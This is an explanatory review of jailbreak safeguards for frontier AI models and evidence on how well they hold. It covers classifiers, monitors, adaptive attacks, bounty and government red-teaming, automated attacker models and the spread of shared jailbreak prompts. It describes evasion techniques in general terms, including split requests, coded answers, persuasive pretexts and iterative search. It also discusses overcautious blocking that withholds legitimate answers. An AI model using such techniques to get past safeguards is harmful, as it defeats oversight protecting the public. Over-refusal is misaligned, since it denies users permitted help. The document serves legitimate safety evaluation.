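Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text so that the prompt classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that the answer classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. These disguises also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate on difficult science questions, with one attack reducing its accuracy from 74% to 32% and another to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

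Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It needed more compute, so they next put a lighter classifier in front of it to decide which exchanges needed a closer look. The lighter classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users, because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is an activation classifier, which multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that harmful content is likely. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the classifier. The model has already computed the activations, so the classifier adds little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion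 for a small separate classifier.

The activation classifier also tends to make different mistakes from a separate one, so the two work better together than either does alone.

The researchers paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of them at half the detail of an unprotected model.

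| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation classifier, then a separate one | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in security is less so because the counts are so small. If the final system were no harder to break than the first, and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both systems would be in the final one, given how few attempts were made on it. Other results also suggest that security improved. Attackers found four methods that got the first-generation system to answer all eight questions,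 but found none in an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper. Their own version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that difference must have come from something other than the new design.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The failure to find one for the final system is therefore better evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find than that none exist.

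### The monitors around GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, for Sol and the cheaper Terra. When the model's activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk cases and has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

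A second system, from OpenAI, scans every conversation in two stages. The first picks out anything related to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. The second, a language model trained to reason about safety, compares the reply with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI's first stage therefore screens by subject, unlike Anthropic's, which screens for signs of harm. Screening by subject probably sends more harmless traffic to the second stage, but an attacker then has to disguise the topic as well as the purpose.

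OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against this attack, it succeeded on none. That result covers only this attack, and outside testers found other universal jailbreaks.

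On a separate set of difficult examples, the two-stage system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside them, and a monitor that blocked everything would catch 100%.

### Missed harm and false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier, like a system that monitors users, can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 95 harmful requests but also block about 50,000 harmless ones, more than 500 for every harmful request it stops.

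The lab can catch more harmful requests by lowering the classifier's blocking threshold. If a lower threshold caught 99 harmful requests but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, the lab would stop four more harmful requests and block another 150,000 harmless ones. That would be absurd if the four could lead only to scams, but it might be reasonable if they could lead to a weapon that kills thousands of people.

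Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous requests. The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the boundary may obtain only material in the margin, which is probably harmless.

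In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, although security professionals do this every day.
- They block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Much of the safety margin lies here.
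- They should allow benign uses, such as debugging, so any block in this category is probably a mistake.

A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model. A user who needed Fable 5's abilities still loses out. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On those figures, the safeguards withheld about two-fifths of the correct answers Fable 5 could have given on the test.

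OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on previous models. This is good evidence that the safeguards became stricter, but weak evidence that they became more accurate, because many of the additional blocks may be of harmless requests. In the example above, a classifier that already caught 95 of 100 harmful requests could catch only five more. If its total number of blocks rose tenfold, to about 500,000, nearly all the additional blocked requests would be harmless. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the blocked activity was genuine attacks, and acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of some honest users, who can retry their prompts on a weaker model.

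Improving the classifier itself can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. An 85% cut would reduce the 50,000 false alarms in the example to 7,500.

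Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it does not report how often the classifier missed harm before and after the change. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from weakening security. The system still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains of little use to many professional biologists.

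### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence can do well against existing attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Researchers learned this from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, with small changes that make an AI system misclassify them. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the defences' developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

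Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 language model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The automated attacks all worked by trial and error. A program proposed prompts, scored the results, and used the most promising prompts to produce better ones. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

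Only two of the 12 defences were mainly intended to stop jailbreaks. One, RPO, adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and the best attack on it succeeded 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material, and the attack on it succeeded every time.

The other ten were defences against prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party:

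- Two of them add reminders of the user's real task. The success rate was as low as 1% in a standard test and rose above 95% with an adaptive attack.
- Training against known attacks did no better. For one such defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Of four separate filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
- One defence reruns the model with a hidden instruction and compares its actions. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

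Fixed tests are misleading partly because developers often build a defence from the same attacks they later test it on. A filter that had only memorised 1,000 known jailbreaks would score 100% on a test of those jailbreaks and stop no new ones. Even without this overlap, old attacks aren't a fair sample of future ones, since attackers abandon methods that fail and look for others. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence secure and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

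On a subset of the tests, their automated search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every one. A developer who relies on automated searches alone will probably miss weaknesses that people can find.

By this standard, the results from Anthropic and OpenAI vary in quality. The reduction from 86% to under 5% came from a fixed set of attacks, although the set included new ones. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. This figure also came from a fixed set of attacks and is not evidence about the next technique. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's bounty programmes are much better tests. In the first one, Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and which of their answers had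 scored as successes, then let them try again.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a criminal might not have, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Their program could see most of the filters' confidence scores for whether a prompt was malicious, and could use a great deal of computing power. Three of the four filters were also small models, and the study did not include Constitutional Classifiers. Its results are a good reason to distrust near-zero attack success rates from fixed tests, but they don't show that every defence can be broken with few resources. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

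### Removing dangerous knowledge

All these defences are meant to stop a model from revealing what it knows. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The researchers first searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that contained the terms but were harmless. The full filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

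The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did about as well as chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on other subjects. The filtered models also resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge when retrained on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

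A prompt can't bring out a fact that the model never learned, but the user can include that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models then did well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper gains little from a model that repeats it. But a more capable model might also explain the paper, combine it with others and correct the reader's mistakes. A test of short factual questions doesn't measure that kind of help.

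Adding a version of Circuit Breakers made the models worse at using dangerous passages in the prompt, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Even without retraining, a determined attacker may be able to get past the added protection, since Nasr and colleagues easily broke the original Circuit Breakers with prompts alone.

The experiment leaves open how well filtering would work on the largest models, which might infer missing facts from related facts. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models can access. Filtering looks less promising for cyberattacks, because a model that had never learned how software fails would also be poor at writing and repairing it.

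## Expert attacks on released models

An attacker who uses a finished product has to get past its refusal training, classifiers and monitoring together. Government testers, research organisations and prize competitors have all tried. Skilled people now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended systems, but other systems still fail against techniques that anyone can find online.

### How long government experts need

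British government staff have tested leading AI systems since 2023. With the companies' cooperation, they pose as attackers to test safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers about as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

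An expert broke one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking those of a system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

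This comparison covers only two systems, which the institute does not name. If they come from different companies, part of the gap may come from differences in spending on safeguards rather than from six months of progress. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

Safeguards also protect some subjects much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Companies have concentrated their classifiers on biology, where few honest users need the most dangerous answers.

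More capable models are not automatically harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan AI, which ran a public competition to attack AI agents, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often the competition's attacks succeeded on them. The test scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, companies with weak safeguards could improve them considerably without waiting for a scientific advance.

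### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps.

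OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept the institute from testing the final version properly, so it could not determine whether the updates worked.

The jailbreak mattered because GPT-5.5 was good at hacking. In a separate test of ability, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. But the simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, so a real company might have stopped the model.

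The institute attacked GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the safeguards before the next round. OpenAI says in its system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's account is more credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate these failures.

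The institute's experts could see how the monitors judged each attempt. They could also read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block a reply, and they knew the exact wording of its policy. It is unclear how many hours the same jailbreaks would take without this information.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. This offers only limited reassurance, because the institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had blocked earlier ones.

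OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks would have cost roughly $1 million if an hour on an A100 chip costs $1.50. OpenAI used the results to strengthen its safeguards, but the institute still expected people to find more jailbreaks, so computing power evidently can't replace skilled attackers.

OpenAI claims a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a fifth of Sol's. Sol scored much higher, 98.1%, for safe replies to real cybersecurity prompts, but most real users are not trying to break the model.

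OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated searches. These are the company's own results, and jailbreaks that a developer already knows about are an easy test. In late September, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of attacks that Astra carried out in simulations without authorisation, which is a different problem from misuse.

### Comparing four companies with the same attacks

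In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, to compare how well the companies defend their models, something the institute's trends report does not show. The researchers work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that also tests models for developers before release.

They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tested each combination in up to three stages:

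1. They tried it on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. It advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests in that domain, and it had to succeed on at least half.
3. They ran it on all 72 requests in the domain. If it succeeded on at least three quarters, they counted it as a universal jailbreak.

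An attack counted as successful only if the model's reply satisfied three automated judges. The reply had to help with the harmful request, stay on topic, and contain at least half of the harmful details the researchers were looking for. The researchers checked the judges against human labels for 600 replies. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks.

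The table shows how many combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

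Expertise helped greatly against the weaker systems. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The expert mostly left out techniques that rarely help, and did not tailor the choices to any model or domain. An expert who tailored them could probably find even more combinations that work. Neither the random combinations nor the expert's produced a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

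The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower cost of $24 per jailbreak for cyberattacks with Grok, which is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably and allows for near-duplicates. By that estimate, a jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206 with Grok and $581 with Gemini, which would still deter almost nobody.

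Even the weaker systems did better on biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The researchers also sent each system the harmful requests without any jailbreak, as a control, and the results suggest why. Gemini's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but no more than 3% in any other domain. Google evidently can build such a block and had applied it mainly to biology.

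Anthropic's system for Fable 5 blocked all of these plain requests in all five domains. OpenAI's system blocked most of the requests about biology and cyberattacks, but left most of the others for the model itself to refuse. Those refusals held against all 1,500 combinations, so a system can pass this test without strong blocking before the model answers.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert had found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks, and random search found more jailbreaks on it overall.

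Timm and colleagues propose the test as a minimum standard because companies can pass it with defences that their competitors have already described and used. They also warn that a terrorist can try another model if one refuses. If several models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, the risk depends largely on the one with the weakest safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute considers it very difficult to defend every system that reaches a dangerous level of ability, because such systems become cheaper to build over time. But it argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when criminals get the same help elsewhere, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. This works only while the strongest models can do something harmful that weaker ones cannot. The leaderboard does not measure that difference, because the researchers did not check whether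 the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

None of FAR.AI's combinations worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Similarly, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, about two months after the institute reported breaking it in six hours.

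These results are compatible because the attackers worked differently. FAR.AI wrote its prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the model's replies. The institute's experts could study each failed attempt, including the safeguards' assessment of it, and change the next one. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

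FAR.AI left out an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. FAR.AI's result is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do if they can use that technique or develop a similar one.

Timing may also have mattered. OpenAI had worked to block the institute's jailbreaks by the time GPT-5.6 launched, and FAR.AI tested the released version in the week of 13 July. Some combinations that failed in FAR.AI's tests might have worked on the versions the institute attacked.

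The institute's ability to adapt its attacks probably explains most of the difference between its results and FAR.AI's. Nasr and colleagues also used adaptive attacks to break defences that had done well in fixed tests. An easier task probably doesn't explain the institute's success, because some of its jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools, whereas FAR.AI tested answers in an ordinary chat with at most a few scripted follow-ups. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI itself describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

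### Automated attacks on Claude

An attacker without expertise can still adapt by having another AI model rewrite the prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1. The attacking model tried to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, with no human expert involved. Five AI models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree that a reply was harmful.

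| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | Not tested |

The difference between the adaptive search and the fixed disguises supports the explanation for the GPT-5.6 results. Adaptive attacks also tended to succeed quickly, usually within the first one or two rewordings.

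These are success rates for individual requests, so they don't conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Across the adaptive search and the persuasive rewording, 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable", which is true in the sense that someone with thousands of harmful requests will get some answers. But someone who needs one particular answer from Fable 5 would usually fail with these methods, although a longer or more skilful attack might succeed.

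The requests also went well beyond weapons and cyberattacks to include insults, medical advice and copyright infringement, where Anthropic does not concentrate its strongest classifiers. On cybersecurity requests alone, the adaptive search succeeded 11.4% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 0.6% with Fable 5. Fable 5's stricter classifiers may account for this improvement, but Franco did not test their effect separately.

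Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It returned some text for 56% of the attempts in these two types of attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8). An empty reply prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, but blocking replies this often may also keep honest users from getting answers.

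Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, with 8.2% of attempts succeeding across the two types of attack. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, so a better attacker may explain some of the increase. The result also depends on AI judges, and nobody has checked a large sample of their decisions by hand. Counting only replies that all five judges called harmful lowers the rates to 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. The size of the decline is uncertain, but the study is fair evidence that an update can weaken a model's resistance to some attacks.

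### Prizes and the interests of testers

Anthropic has paid members of the public to look for jailbreaks. If one person had won the full $15,000 in its first programme, the prize would have come to about $3 for each hour that all participants together spent. A criminal group or an intelligence service might value a working jailbreak far more highly and assign better-paid people to look for one.

Participants in bounty programmes can also miss universal jailbreaks that other experts find, as they did in a later Anthropic programme. The UK AI Security Institute lists these programmes among a company's safeguards because they help the company find and repair attacks that are already spreading online. They can be useful for that even if their results are weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

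The interests of those who fund and run a test also matter. Anthropic funds its bounties, sets the rules and decides which reports qualify. The UK institute is part of the government and has no product to sell, but it needs the companies' cooperation to get special access. FAR.AI works with developers whose models it ranks. Franco's institute in Turin says that Anthropic had no part in its study, but the institute also develops the attack software used in the study. None of these interests shows that a result is wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that go against the interests of whoever reports them, such as OpenAI's account of how often the UK institute broke GPT-5.6.

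### What a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that a system had a jailbreak when the testers found it. A failed search can't prove that there is none, but it can limit how common jailbreaks are among the attacks that the testers were searching. Suppose that a share p of all combinations would work. If the testers pick n of them at random, the chance that every one fails is

(1 − p)^n

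If none of n random tries succeeds, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the share of tries that would succeed is below 3/n, because if the share were 3/n, the chance of all n tries failing would be about 5%. After 1,000 tries without a success, the limit is 0.3%.

That limit still allows for many undiscovered jailbreaks. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them (0.3% of 100 million) could have worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol without appearing in the random sample. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, because the expert chose combinations that tend to work, but the formula doesn't account for those failures.

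Timm and colleagues used the same rule to calculate their limit of $14,200. Their formula estimates an average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less, although they describe the limit as the least an attacker would probably have to spend. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, about one attacker in four would find a jailbreak within the first 100 tries. The limit applies only to an attacker who picks combinations at random from this collection. One who learns from each reply might spend much more or much less.

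The rule also applies to time if the chance of success is the same in every hour. Anthropic's bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the final version of the second-generation classifiers in an estimated 1,736 hours. With 95% confidence, people like them would need at least about 580 hours on average to find one (1,736 ÷ 3). That is strong protection against people of similar skill working under similar conditions. The result doesn't show how long the UK institute's experts would need, and they may be closer in skill to the attackers who worry governments most.

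## The skill, time and money that misuse takes

The UK institute's testers broke GPT-5.6 within hours, but they do this for a living, and few people who want to misuse a model have their experience. Getting past the safeguards is also only part of the work. Someone who wants to do serious harm with a model's help may need:

- skill at prompting, to get answers that the lab wants to withhold
- knowledge of the harmful task, to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers
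- time and money, for repeated attempts or for the computing power to automate them
- accounts, which the lab can close and which it reserves for vetted customers in the case of its most sensitive models
- the means to act outside the computer, such as a laboratory, materials and practised hands.

A person can know how to jailbreak a model without knowing enough science to judge its answers. Imagine a student who has spent a year on jailbreak forums but has never worked in a laboratory. He gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but he can't tell that the answer names the wrong ingredient at one step. A virologist would notice the mistake immediately, but might never have got the model to answer.

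Anthropic draws the same distinction in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores expertise in hacking separately from expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that anyone can use may still give an experienced hacker nothing new. Anthropic also gives a lower score to a jailbreak that produces many results when only some of them work, because the user must already know enough to pick out the ones that do.

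### How well ordinary users write jailbreaks

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. All of them had used ChatGPT before. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed those in the lower half of the scale as novices and those in the upper half as experts, with 46 in each group. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

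Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the fake news story, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, failed too. Many novices then invented a pretext. One new kind of pretext was that the fake news would protect somebody, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Most of the experts imitated prompts that were already circulating online.

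Yu and colleagues say that users often succeeded regardless of their expertise. Many novices did succeed, but experience clearly helped. Experts got detailed answers more often, and some novices got none. The groups are rough because people may misjudge their own skill. Writing fake news is a mild request, and GPT-3.5 probably had looser safeguards against it than against helping with a weapon, so the study is weak evidence about what novices could get from a model with classifiers.

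Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). Full automation worked much better. The researchers built a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote failed prompts while another scored the replies. It turned 729 of 766 failed human-written prompts into ones that got harmful answers.

### How jailbreak prompts spread

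People can copy a jailbreak without knowing how to write one. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. At least 803 accounts had posted the prompts, and 632 of those accounts posted only once. Only 28 accounts kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days, but anyone could use their work.

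Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average, and the 11 larger ones lasted 208. They suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest.

Jailbreak prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took more than 100 days to reach other platforms. A lab that watches only public forums could miss a working jailbreak for months.

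On GPT-3.5, the tested jailbreak prompts raised the share of forbidden questions answered from 41% to 69% on average, and the best prompt raised it to nearly 100%. The 41% baseline is high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often answered without a jailbreak.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the adversarial prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 48% of the time, and this rose to 78% when the researchers changed 5% of the words and to 86% when they changed 10%. The update seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the methods behind them.

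By 2026, copying known jailbreaks still helps against some leading models but probably not against the best-defended ones. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used building blocks that a person could find with about 15 minutes of searching. FAR.AI used the same toolkit on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak for either. This evidence is indirect, because FAR.AI recombined known techniques rather than pasting in old prompts word for word. An old prompt would probably do worse than a new combination, because labs have had time to train against it. A fresh prompt that nobody has reported might do better.

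### Reasoning models as attackers

A novice can also leave the persuasion to another AI model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests. Each attacking model received one set of instructions, then planned and held a ten-turn conversation without further help. Three AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

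The paper reports an overall success rate of 97%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests earned a 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This measure would still come to about 98% (1 − 0.9³⁶) even if each pairing had only a 10% chance of success, independently of the others.

At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of the requests with DeepSeek-V3 as the target, 61% with GPT-4o, 34% with OpenAI's o4-mini and 3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no model gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference to most targets but almost none to Claude.

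The attackers differed as much as the targets did. DeepSeek-R1 broke at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen often revealed its strategy to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is now cheap and open to non-experts. This is fair for weakly defended models, although most of the attackers' persuasive techniques came from instructions that the researchers had written. A novice would need to write or copy similar instructions, but could then reuse them for any request. Such attacks are much less reliable against the best-defended models. In Franco's later study of Claude Fable 5, fewer than 3% of automated attempts succeeded.

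### The gap between attacker and target

When one model is used to attack another, success depends partly on which of them is more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The attackers were 22 downloadable models whose refusals the researchers had removed by retraining on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave each attack method up to 25 attempts per request and used the best method's results for each pairing.

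They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

The logarithms make a given gain count for more near the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The success rate s then follows a curve that differs somewhat between targets. The median curve is

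ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The table shows what this curve predicts for an attacker that scores 60%.

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

An attacker whose ability stays the same will therefore do worse against each more capable generation of models. To apply this to people, Panfilov and colleagues assume a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. On the median curve, that person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, 11% against one that scored 95%, and less than 1% against one that scored 99%.

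The curve is less encouraging for a model already on the market, because its ability stays fixed while better attackers become available to download. Against a target that scores 80%, an attacker that improves from 60% to 80% raises its success rate from 8% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that labs retest existing products whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model.

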